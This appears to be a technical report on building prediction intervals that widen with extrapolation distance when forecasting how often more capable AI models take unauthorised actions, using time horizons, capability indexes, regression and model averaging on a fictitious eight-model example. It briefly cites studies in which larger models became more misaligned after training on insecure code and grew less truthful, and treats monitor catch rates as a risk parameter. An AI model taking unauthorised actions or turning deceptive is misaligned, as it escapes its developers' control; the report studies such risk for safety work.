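# Widening prediction intervals with distance from data in AI risk estimates

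## Risk trends across AI models and what a prediction interval promises

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. AI safety needs such ranges because risk estimates often concern AI models that nobody has tested. Typically, a developer has measured how often its past AI models took unauthorised actions and must estimate the rate for a new AI model more capable than any of them. The developer can fit a trend to the past rates and extend it to the new model's capability level. The data constrain the trend less the further it extends beyond the most capable tested model, so the prediction interval should widen.

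Unauthorised actions of this kind are a sign of misalignment, which means that an AI model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended. A full risk estimate combines several input numbers, called risk parameters, usually by simulation. Two examples are the rate of these unauthorised actions and the share of them that a monitoring system catches.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found "no consensus on what the state of the art is", even though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for state-of-the-art methods. It compares two leading proposals. One splits a risk into scenarios and estimates for each how often an attack starts, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does, with experts translating benchmark scores into these parameters. The other uses a Bayesian network,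 a graph in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables feeding into it, to compute the chance that a threat crosses a set limit. The worked versions of both concern AI-assisted cyberattacks and rely on expert judgment where measurements are lacking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar lack of stable consensus across the wider field and attributes this to the pace of technological change.

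Checking the estimates is even harder. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes covered by AI risk estimates have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues add that loss-of-control scenarios have no historical analogues. Because failure data are missing, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors for coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of point probabilities. A predicted rate of misbehaviour in tests is easier to check, because the developer can run the same tests on the next AI model and see whether the rate falls within the interval.

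### The capability axis

A trend in misbehaviour is plotted along a capability axis, a scale that orders AI models by release date, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) or some measure of ability. The observed range is the part of the axis where the tested AI models lie. Extrapolation means predicting outside that range, and the extrapolation distance is how far outside it the new AI model lies.

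One common measure of ability is the time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is the length, in human working time, of tasks that an AI model completes with 50% success (METR also gives an 80% version). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines it formally. Let p(t) be the probability that a given AI model solves a task drawn from those that take a human expert time t, and suppose that p(t) falls as t grows. The time horizon at success level q is the value of t at which p(t) = q. The paper puts GPT-4's 50% time horizon at 4 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at around 2 hours 17 minutes. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, but it is easy to misread as the time an AI model can work unattended. METR notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they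 solve several times faster than people do.

Epoch AI, a research group, instead combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing AI models that have scores on several of them. The index can therefore span years in which individual benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best AI models all score near the maximum. But, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index is harder to interpret than minutes of human work. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into expected scores on each benchmark. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as higher than an earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

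An AI model's position on either scale is an estimate. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from late 2025, a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier error bars were about a factor of 2 in each direction, and they widened as AI models approached the limit of what the test tasks could measure. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a revision to the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

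The trend in AI models' time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

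### The log-odds scale

Rates lie between 0 and 1, and a straight line does not stay there. A line through rates of 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% reaches zero one step to the left of the data and turns negative after that. Analysts therefore usually fit the trend to the log-odds of the rate p, which is

log(p / (1 − p)),

with the natural logarithm. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 1% has −4.6 and a rate of 0.1% has −6.9. While the rate is small, adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles it. From 50% the same step leads only to about 67%, so the curve bends before it reaches 100%. Any value on this scale converts back into a possible rate, and so do both ends of any interval.

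METR uses the same scale for capability. It fits each AI model's success probability p as log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t), where t is again the human working time and α and β are fitted. The scale keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, but the trend may still not be straight on it. A rate of zero also has no finite value on this scale, so if an AI model never misbehaved in testing, the analyst has to fit the counts themselves (the number of incidents and the number of runs) instead of a transformed rate.

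### The eight-model example

This report compares methods throughout using the fictitious data below, which represent eight AI models that a developer has put through the same tests. The capability x is the number of times the time horizon has doubled since the first model.

| x | Time horizon relative to the first | Log-odds of misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6.1 | 0.22% |
| 1 | 2 | −5.5 | 0.41% |
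| 2 | 4 | −5.6 | 0.37% |
| 3 | 8 | −4.9 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 16 | −4.9 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 32 | −4.3 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 64 | −4.4 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 128 | −3.8 | 2.2% |

The developer wants the rate for one AI model at x = 10 and another at x = 14. These targets lie 3 and 7 doublings beyond the data, and the second distance equals the full range of the data.

Both targets are fairly close in calendar time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) uses them to report a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that pace, x = 10 is eleven months away and x = 14 is about two years away.

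The example treats every x as exact, but real data are less precise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans three and a half doublings, more than the distance from x = 7 to x = 10.

### Three kinds of interval

Confidence, credible and prediction intervals are easiest to tell apart when there is no trend. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten equally capable AI models have log-odds of misbehaviour that are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of −5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4.

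A 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from −5.29 to −4.71, or from 0.50% to 0.89% as rates. The 95% refers to the procedure, meaning that if someone repeatedly drew ten such AI models and computed the interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. A 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution expressing what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Given that prior and the data, the interval contains the average with 95% probability. The two intervals here have the same endpoints with the standard uninformative prior, but they can differ considerably with a strong one.

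Both concern an average. The developer is asking about the eleventh AI model, which will deviate from that average by its own amount. A 95% prediction interval for it runs from −5.95 to −4.05, or from 0.26% to 1.7%. More data would do little to shrink that interval. With a hundred AI models instead of ten, the confidence interval would narrow from ±0.29 to ±0.08, but the prediction interval only from ±0.95 to ±0.80. A developer who quotes the confidence band around a trend line as the range for the next AI model will therefore be wrong much more often than the stated 5%.

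### Coverage on average and at one capability level

Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. Marginal coverage is that share across all cases, with capability levels in whatever mix they occur. Conditional coverage is that share at one capability level, such as among AI models at x = 10.

Marginal and conditional coverage can differ greatly. Suppose someone repeatedly applies a method to ten AI models, nine inside the observed range and one beyond it, and the intervals always contain the nine inside values and miss the outside one. Marginal coverage is then 90%, but conditional coverage at the outside level is zero. Only conditional coverage is useful for a risk estimate about a more capable AI model. The ordinary regression interval has the right conditional coverage at every x, inside or outside the observed range, if its assumptions about the noise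 and the shape of the trend are true, and the assumption about shape causes most of the problems.

### Three sources of error

Write g(x) for the true trend and f(x) for the trend shape that the analyst has chosen, such as a straight line. The gap between the next observation and its prediction is then a sum of three parts:

error = noise + (best-possible f(x) − fitted f(x)) + (g(x) − best-possible f(x)).

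Noise is whatever moves a single observation off the trend. Some of it comes from chance in testing. An AI model with a true misbehavior rate of 0.74% will misbehave in about seven of 1,000 independent runs, and chance alone gives its measured log-odds a standard error of about 0.37, enough to raise or lower the measured rate by a factor of almost 1.5. Some noise also comes from real differences between AI models, since two equally capable models can have had different training. In the usual statistical models, noise is as large at x = 14 as at x = 3.

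The middle term is uncertainty about the fitted parameters, here the height and slope of the line. Its effect grows with distance from the centre of the data at x = 3.5, because an error in the slope tilts the line about that point. A slope error of 0.05 shifts the prediction by less than 0.2 at x = 7 and by more than 0.5 at x = 14. Testing more AI models reduces this uncertainty.

The last term is uncertainty about the trend's shape, which more data from the same observed range may barely reduce. A straight line through the eight points reaches about 5% at x = 10 and 15% at x = 14. If the rate stopped rising just after x = 7, it would be near 2% at both. Both shapes fit the eight points equally well. Capability trends have the same problem. METR declines to fit a levelling-off curve to time horizons because the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, so small changes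 in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Few studies relate misalignment itself to the size or capability of AI models, and those that do give little reason to be confident about the shape of the trend. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured how far 13 AI models became generally misaligned after further training on insecure code. Larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67, and size explained 45% of the variance. The models above 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) drive that correlation. The smallest showed almost no effect, so a developer who had tested only small models would probably have concluded that size makes no difference.

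*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that, across eight AI models in the Pythia family, models with higher scores on a reasoning benchmark had lower scores on a truthfulness benchmark, with a correlation of −0.989. Among larger AI models from three other families, the correlation was positive, above +0.78. A near-perfect fit across eight models therefore did not ensure that the trend would hold for others. The comparison changes family as well as size, so scale may not be the whole cause of the reversal, and the benchmarks do not measure rates of misbehaviour.

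Statistical methods for extrapolation treat noise and fitted parameters in broadly similar ways and differ mainly in how they treat the shape of the trend. A regression interval assumes one shape. Averaging methods spread probability over a list of shapes, and a Gaussian-process prior spreads it over a space of curves. Hierarchical statistical models fit several families of AI models together, each from one developer or training lineage, and let the trend vary between families, usually while keeping the same shape. Conformal and bootstrap intervals get their width from the existing data, which do not show how the trend behaves beyond their range.

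## Prediction intervals from a fitted trend line

Ordinary least-squares regression gives the simplest interval that widens with extrapolation distance. The analyst fits a straight line to the log-odds of misbehaviour against capability, extends it to the new AI model's capability x₀, and adds a margin on either side that grows with the distance between x₀ and the centre of the data.

### Where the formula comes from

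Suppose that the log-odds y follow a straight line in capability x, plus noise. The noise is independent from one AI model to the next and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ everywhere. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages over the n tested AI models, and b for the fitted slope. A least-squares line always passes through the point (x̄, ȳ), so the predicted value at x₀ is

ŷ₀ = ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄).

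Penn State's *More Regression* proves that the prediction error has three independent parts, whose variances add up. The new AI model has noise of its own, with variance σ². The average ȳ, which sets the height of the line, has variance σ²/n. The slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)² over the tested AI models, and any error in the slope reaches the prediction multiplied by x₀ − x̄. Hence

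variance of the prediction error = σ² [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx].

The analyst does not know σ and has to estimate it from the residuals, which are the gaps between the points and the line. The estimate s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − 2. Since s is uncertain too, the margin uses a multiplier t from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which exceeds the normal multiplier when n is small. The prediction interval is then

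ŷ₀ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

Under the square root, the 1 accounts for noise in the new observation, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx for uncertainty about its slope. Dropping the 1 gives the narrower confidence interval for the line itself.

### The eight-model example on a straight line

In the eight-model example, x̄ is 3.5, Sxx is 42 and the residual standard deviation s is 0.195. The fitted slope is 0.304, so each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.35. With six degrees of freedom, the 95% multiplier is 2.45, a quarter more than the 1.96 that would apply if the analyst knew σ.

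| Capability x | Slope term under the root | Half-width (log-odds) | Predicted rate | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (centre) | 0 | 0.51 | 0.71% | 0.43% to 1.2% |
| 7 (last tested) | 0.29 | 0.57 | 2.0% | 1.2% to 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 4.9% | 2.5% to 9.4% |
| 14 | 2.63 | 0.92 | 14.8% | 6.5% to 30.5% |

At x = 10, uncertainty about the slope contributes about as much variance as the noise, and at x = 14 it contributes 70% of the total. The interval widens from about 7 percentage points at x = 10 to 24 at x = 14, which is much more than its half-width grows in log-odds. Most of the widening in percentage points comes from the rising predicted rate, because a fixed step in log-odds covers more percentage points at 15% than at 5%.

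The half-width itself grows rather slowly. Far from the data the slope term swamps the other two, and the half-width approaches t·s/√Sxx times the distance from the centre, or 0.074 log-odds per doubling. It never grows faster than that, and between x = 10 and x = 14 it grows by only 0.057 per doubling. So the width grows at most in proportion to the distance. (A curved trend widens faster, since an error in the curvature grows with the square of the distance.)

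This widening accounts only for uncertainty about which straight line is right, not for the possibility that the trend isn't a straight line. If the rate had levelled off near 2% just after x = 7, the true rate would lie a little below the interval at x = 10 and far below the wider interval at x = 14, where the lower end is 6.5%.

The developer can use the formula to decide what to test next. If s stayed the same, testing eight more AI models at the same capability levels as the first eight would reduce the half-width at x = 14 from 0.92 to about 0.65. Testing just one model at x = 10 would reduce it almost as much, to about 0.70, because a point so far from the centre nearly doubles Sxx. That one test could also reveal a bend in the trend, which more tests inside the observed range could easily miss.

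### Conditions on the formula

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* lists the conditions for using the formula: a linear trend, independent errors, normal errors, equal error variances, and a value of x₀ within the scope of the regression model. A developer who extrapolates violates the last condition. The course notes *Prediction and Robustness* advise against extrapolating where it can be avoided, because the data give no evidence that the linear relationship continues outside the observed range. That advice is sound when there is a choice, but someone who must estimate a rate for an untested AI model has to extrapolate, and can only be open about how much the estimate depends on the fitted line.

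The other conditions are also doubtful for AI models. Successive models from one developer share data, code and training methods, so their deviations from the trend probably resemble one another. If so, eight such models provide less information than eight independent ones, and the formula gives too narrow an interval.

The variances are also unlikely to be equal, because log-odds estimates are less precise for rarer behaviour. If the developer ran each AI model 10,000 times, chance alone would produce a standard error of about 0.21 for the first model (about 22 incidents) and 0.07 for the eighth (about 220 incidents). Fitting the incident counts directly, with a term for extra variation between AI models, accounts for this difference in precision.

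Penn State notes that the assumption of normally distributed errors matters more for a prediction interval than for a confidence interval. Errors tend to average out in the fitted line, but a prediction interval must also cover the new AI model's own error, which is not averaged with any others. If AI models occasionally fall far from the trend, a 95% interval that assumes normal errors will miss more than 5% of new models, and eight residuals are far too few to rule out such large deviations.

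### Several predictors and hidden extrapolation

A developer may want to predict misbehaviour from more than one quantity, such as capability and training compute together. Let X be a matrix with one row for each tested AI model, holding a 1 (for the intercept) followed by its values on each predictor, and let the vector x₀ hold the same entries for the new AI model. The prediction interval becomes

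ŷ₀ ± t · s · √(1 + h₀), with h₀ = x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀,

where t now has n − p degrees of freedom and p is the number of columns in X. The quantity h₀ is the leverage of the new point. It measures how far the point lies from the centre of the data, taking into account how the predictors vary together. With one predictor it reduces to 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx, the expression in the straight-line formula.

Dalhousie University's *Leverage* classifies a new point as an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage in the data set. In the eight-model example, the largest leverage is 0.42, at the two ends of the range. The targets at x = 10 and x = 14 exceed it, with leverages of 1.13 and 2.75. *Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2021), from the documentation for the statistics program JMP, describes a similar check that compares the new point's leverage with a user-chosen multiple of either the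 largest or the average leverage.

The test is most useful with several predictors, because a new point can lie within the range of every predictor and still be far from all the data. Statisticians call this hidden extrapolation. Suppose the training compute of the eight AI models, measured in doublings relative to the first, was 0, 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5 and 7. The correlation between compute and capability is then 0.95. The developer builds a small, efficient AI model with the capability of the seventh (x = 6) and the compute of the fourth (two doublings). Neither value is unusual on its own, but no tested AI model combined them. The new leverage is 4.1, while the largest among the eight is 0.47. For the same s, the interval is wider than the one at x = 14 in the single-predictor fit.

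Capability and compute rose together in the data, so the eight points show fairly well what happens when both increase but hardly at all what happens when only one does. A real example from Dalhousie University uses measurements of ten wooden beams, with strength predicted from density and moisture. Beam 4 was neither the lightest nor the driest, but it had the highest leverage, 0.60, because it was both light and dry, and light beams were usually moist. When the lecturer added a squared moisture term, a different beam had the highest leverage. Leverage therefore measures how far a point is from the rest of the data under a chosen equation, and a leverage value cannot show that the equation is wrong.

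### Which distance counts

Stretching some parts of the capability axis more than others changes both the extrapolation distance and the prediction. Changing the axis's units or starting point has no effect, because the formula divides the squared distance by Sxx, which changes in the same proportion.

Release date is the easiest alternative to time horizon. Say that the first four doublings in the example took seven months each, close to the long-run pace of 6 to 7 months that METR reported in January 2026, and that the last three took the more recent 3.6 months each, a pace that then continues. A straight line against release date then gives these results:

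| Axis | Variance explained | Prediction at x = 10 | Prediction at x = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of time horizon | 94% | 4.9% (2.5% to 9.4%) | 14.8% (6.5% to 30.5%) |
| Release date | 93% | 3.0% (1.5% to 5.9%) | 6.2% (2.7% to 13.5%) |

Both lines fit the past about equally well, but on the date axis the predicted rate at x = 14 is less than half as high and the slope term is about half as large. Because capability growth has sped up, a target seven doublings ahead is closer in months, relative to the length of the record, than it is in doublings. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that its axis is the wrong one.

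The choice between calendar time and capability as the predictor has to depend on what drives misbehaviour. If capability drives it, a trend fitted to calendar time breaks whenever progress speeds up. If the causes are training methods and safety work that change from year to year, a trend fitted to capability may have held only because capability happened to rise over the same years. Including both predictors in one regression doesn't solve the problem, because they are so closely correlated that the regression can barely separate their effects.

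Scaling laws relate an AI model's prediction error (its loss) to the resources used in training, usually measured as compute. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, fit a power law to synthetic small-scale training runs and extend it to a larger one. The power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes once the analyst subtracts the floor that the loss approaches. Their 90% band for the average widens with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs. This band assumes that the power law holds and that the floor is known. Zhao and Ren add that estimating the floor adds uncertainty, and that a change in training method or data can alter the curve itself. Compute is a good axis for scaling laws because they describe AI models trained in a controlled way within one family. It is a worse axis for comparing AI models when developers have found more efficient training methods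 between one model and the next.

Time horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR found time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of five to seven doublings. A constant gap would not matter, because it would shift every AI model equally. But if the gap is closing, a new AI model lies further ahead on one axis than on the other, and a developer should prefer the axis closer to the situations in which it measured misbehaviour.

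### Unequal steps in time horizon

Even within software tasks, doublings of the time horizon are not equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian showed this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible curve f that can only rise:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t).

Here t is the human time, α is the ability of the AI model and f(log₂ t) is the difficulty of the task for AI models in general. The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is comparatively easy for AI models.

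The flat stretch is probably a real feature of these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their curves to four groups at a time and predicted the results in the fifth. Two versions of the flexible curve beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincided for the strongest ones.

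The early points on a trend still affect where the line goes. Suppose the first AI model in the example had a time horizon of 2 minutes, so that the first four doublings led to 32 minutes, and each of those doublings added a quarter as much real capability as a later one. The tested AI models would then span a much narrower range of capability than the original axis suggests. Measured in real capability, the slope term would rise from 1.0 to 2.2 at x = 10 and from 2.6 to 6.4 at x = 14.

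Plotting the ability α instead of the time horizon avoids the problem. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to fit METR's published time horizons, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight-line method therefore seems to have measured ability fairly well, even where its results in minutes were off. A trend fitted to METR's published figures may be less affected by the flat region than one fitted to corrected time horizons.

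That agreement covers only METR's tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same relation for longer tasks, and they sketch a possible future in which the curve bends again beyond one day. The axis could therefore be distorted in the region where the developer wants to extrapolate.

### Error in the new AI model's position

The regression formula treats x₀ as exact. In practice the developer either measures the new AI model's capability, with error, or forecasts it before the AI model exists. If τ is the standard error of x₀, an error of that size shifts the prediction by the slope times τ, so a good approximation is

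variance of the prediction error = s²(1 + h₀) + b²τ².

For Claude Opus 4.5, whose 95% range spans 3.5 doublings, τ is about 0.9 if the error is roughly normal on the doubling scale. At x = 10, the original variance is 0.081 and the new term adds 0.073, so the half-width rises from 0.70 to about 0.96. This widens the interval from 2.5% to 9.4% to one from 1.9% to 11.9%. At x = 14, the half-width rises from 0.92 to about 1.14. The added variance is the same at both targets, but it widens the interval more at the nearer one because the original variance is smaller there.

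The range for Opus 4.5 is also lopsided, with its upper end 2.1 doublings above the estimate and its lower end 1.4 below. A simulation that draws x₀ from the lopsided distribution would put more weight on high capability, and therefore on high rates of misbehaviour, than the normal approximation does.

These ranges narrow when the test suite gains harder tasks and widen again when AI models can complete most of them. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which gave much tighter intervals for recent AI models. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, soon reported a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, around an estimate of about 12 hours, and attributed its width to a nearly saturated benchmark. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were warning in their title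 that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Forecasting the position is no easier. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile was 40 hours. If the forecast is treated as a normal distribution in doublings, its standard deviation is about 0.8 doublings, close to METR's measurement error for Opus 4.5. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

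Errors in the tested AI models' positions on the axis also matter. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor is harmless, provided that the developer measures the new AI model on the same tasks, because the new model's position shifts with the others. Much of what ErnestScribbler found is harmless for this reason, including a rise of 28% to 47% in time horizons after counting failed human attempts, to the extent that the rise is similar for all AI models. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would be harder to dismiss. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the error grows with the time horizon.

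Independent errors in the tested positions flatten the fitted line. They scatter the points sideways, so the same rise in misbehaviour seems to span a wider range of capability. In the example, an error of 0.9 doublings in every x would shrink the slope by about 13%. Correcting for that would raise the prediction at x = 10 from 4.9% to about 6.5%. With the smaller errors typical of older AI models, about a factor of two either way, the slope would shrink by only about 4%.

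### Success curves and noisy task lengths

A time horizon also comes from a fitted curve, so part of the error in x₀ depends on the choice of curve. In March 2026 METR refitted its results with reasonable alternatives, including curves with thicker tails and smoothed averages that assume no formula. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the AI model nearest the limit of the test suite. The 50% time horizon varied between methods by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% time horizon by a factor of 2.

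The standard curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. It predicts near-certain success there, so a few unexpected failures make the fit shallower, which raises the 50% time horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered Opus 4.6 was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. A developer who switches from one success level to the other is therefore measuring a different quantity, which may rank the AI models differently.

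Noise in the task lengths is a separate problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length. For tasks nobody has completed, METR uses an expert's guess, and 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of 4. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. This inflates the 50% time horizons of the strongest AI models.

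To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR used SIMEX. It added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the lengths, recorded how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The corrected 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the uncorrected estimate. METR puts little weight on the exact figure because the method itself extrapolates beyond the data. In its simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the result by 0% to 150%. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent 50% time horizons by only 10% to 15%.

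These corrections change a risk estimate only moderately, even though they look large in hours. At the example's slope of 0.304, a factor of 1.5 in x₀ moves the predicted log-odds by 0.18 and a 36% cut moves them by 0.20, both well below the half-width of 0.70 at x = 10. METR also finds that estimates from reasonable choices of curve generally fall within its published confidence intervals, and it regards task selection as the main source of uncertainty. Using only private tasks, for example, lowers the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. An analyst who has already added the b²τ² term from the published interval should not also add the full spread between curves.

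The noise correction could still bend the trend. It made little difference to 50% time horizons before Opus 4.5, so it would shorten the horizons of only the newest AI models. The same misbehaviour would then correspond to fewer doublings, making the fitted slope steeper.

### Scores above most of the benchmarks

Capability indexes have the same limit as time horizons. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on tests of the AI model published with its release, describes Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index places about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, on one scale, so that a model's score can be compared directly with a benchmark's difficulty. Most of the benchmarks had a difficulty below Mythos Preview's score, which made that score more uncertain than those of weaker models.

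Under the logistic curve that such indexes typically use, the information that one question gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when the chance is even and about 0.02 when it is 98%, so it takes around 13 questions at 98% to give as much information as one with an even chance of success. Even a large number of easy benchmarks therefore provide little information about how far an AI model's ability exceeds their difficulty.

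Anthropic calculates its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars are already large for Mythos Preview but probably still too small, because any two refits share most of their benchmarks and so agree more than refits on independent sets would. For a simple average, the spread between such refits is in theory only half the true sampling error. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score.

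Anthropic used the index to check whether its progress had sped up. It fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to its best scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three AI models before Mythos Preview marked the breakpoint. The data do not settle which breakpoint to use, and the choice can change the gain that the later slope predicts for the next AI model by more than a factor of two. Anthropic says it does not know whether the faster trend will continue.

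A later estimate is close to the bottom of that range. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if that interval is correct, it leaves the time until an AI model reaches x = 10 uncertain by more than a factor of two.

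## Averaging over several trend shapes

In the eight-model example, a quadratic fits the past data about as well as a straight line, but its prediction at x = 14 is too uncertain to be of much use. The best-fitting quadratic is nearly straight. It lowers the sum of squared residuals only from 0.2282 to 0.2267, and because it uses one more degree of freedom, the residual standard deviation rises from 0.195 to 0.213. Its central prediction at x = 14 is 11%, close to the line's 15%, but its 95% prediction interval runs from about 0.13% to 92%, compared with 6.5% to 30.5% for the line.

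The extra width comes from uncertainty about the curvature. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of x² runs from −0.045 to 0.039, so the trend could bend either way. An error of 0.042 in that coefficient moves the curve by 0.3 log-odds at x = 7, which is hard to detect in noisy data, but by 4.4 at x = 14.

A developer who reports only a linear trend assumes that the curvature is exactly zero, while one who reports only a quadratic trend treats a sharp bend as no less plausible in advance than a slight one. Neither assumption is attractive, so statisticians often use a weighted average of both trends.

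### Bayesian model averaging

The standard way to do this is Bayesian model averaging. The analyst lists some candidate shapes S₁, S₂ and so on, and gives each a prior probability p(Sₖ). After seeing the data D, the prediction for the new AI model's log-odds y₀ is a mixture of the predictions from each shape:

p(y₀ | D) = Σ wₖ p(y₀ | D, Sₖ), with wₖ proportional to p(Sₖ) × p(D | Sₖ).

The last factor is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under shape Sₖ, averaged over the prior on the shape's parameters. A flexible shape could have produced many different data sets, so it gives each of them less probability. If the data lie close to a straight line, the linear shape therefore gets a higher marginal likelihood than the quadratic, even though the quadratic fits slightly better.

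Marginal likelihoods are often hard to calculate, and a common shortcut is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a regression with normal errors it is

BIC = n log(RSS/n) + k log n,

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of fitted parameters. The weight wₖ is then roughly proportional to p(Sₖ) exp(−BICₖ/2). In the example, the quadratic's better fit lowers its BIC by 0.05 and its extra parameter raises it by log 8, or 2.08. The line comes out ahead by 2.03, which corresponds to odds of 2.8 to 1. From equal priors, the weights are about 73% for the line and 27% for the quadratic.

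| Capability x | Line | Quadratic | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (centre) | 0.43% to 1.2% | 0.39% to 1.3% | 0.42% to 1.2% |
| 7 (last tested) | 1.2% to 3.5% | 1.0% to 4.0% | 1.1% to 3.7% |
| 10 | 2.5% to 9.4% | 0.8% to 21% | 1.5% to 13% |
| 14 | 6.5% to 30.5% | 0.13% to 92% | 0.8% to 66% |

Inside the observed range, averaging makes hardly any difference. At x = 14 it turns a fairly informative interval into one that excludes little.

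The weights are unreliable, because almost all of the line's advantage comes from the penalty for the extra parameter, and eight points are too few for the BIC to be accurate. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, recommends keeping the term ½k log(2π), which most versions of the approximation omit, because it improved accuracy in the cases he had examined. With that term, the weights become 52% and 48%, and the interval at x = 14 widens to between 0.4% and 81%. An exact calculation would not remove the difficulty, because it needs a prior for the curvature, and a completely flat prior leaves the marginal likelihood undefined.

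Draper also splits the variance of the mixture into two parts. If shape k predicts a mean μₖ with variance σₖ², and μ is the weighted average of the means, then

variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)².

The first sum is the average variance within shapes, and the second is the variance between them. In the example at x = 14, the within-shape part is 1.55. The between-shape part is only 0.02 because the line and the quadratic have similar central predictions. The choice of shape can matter even when the between-shape part is small. Here, uncertainty about the quadratic's curvature causes nearly all of the widening.

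### Four shapes fitted to METR's data

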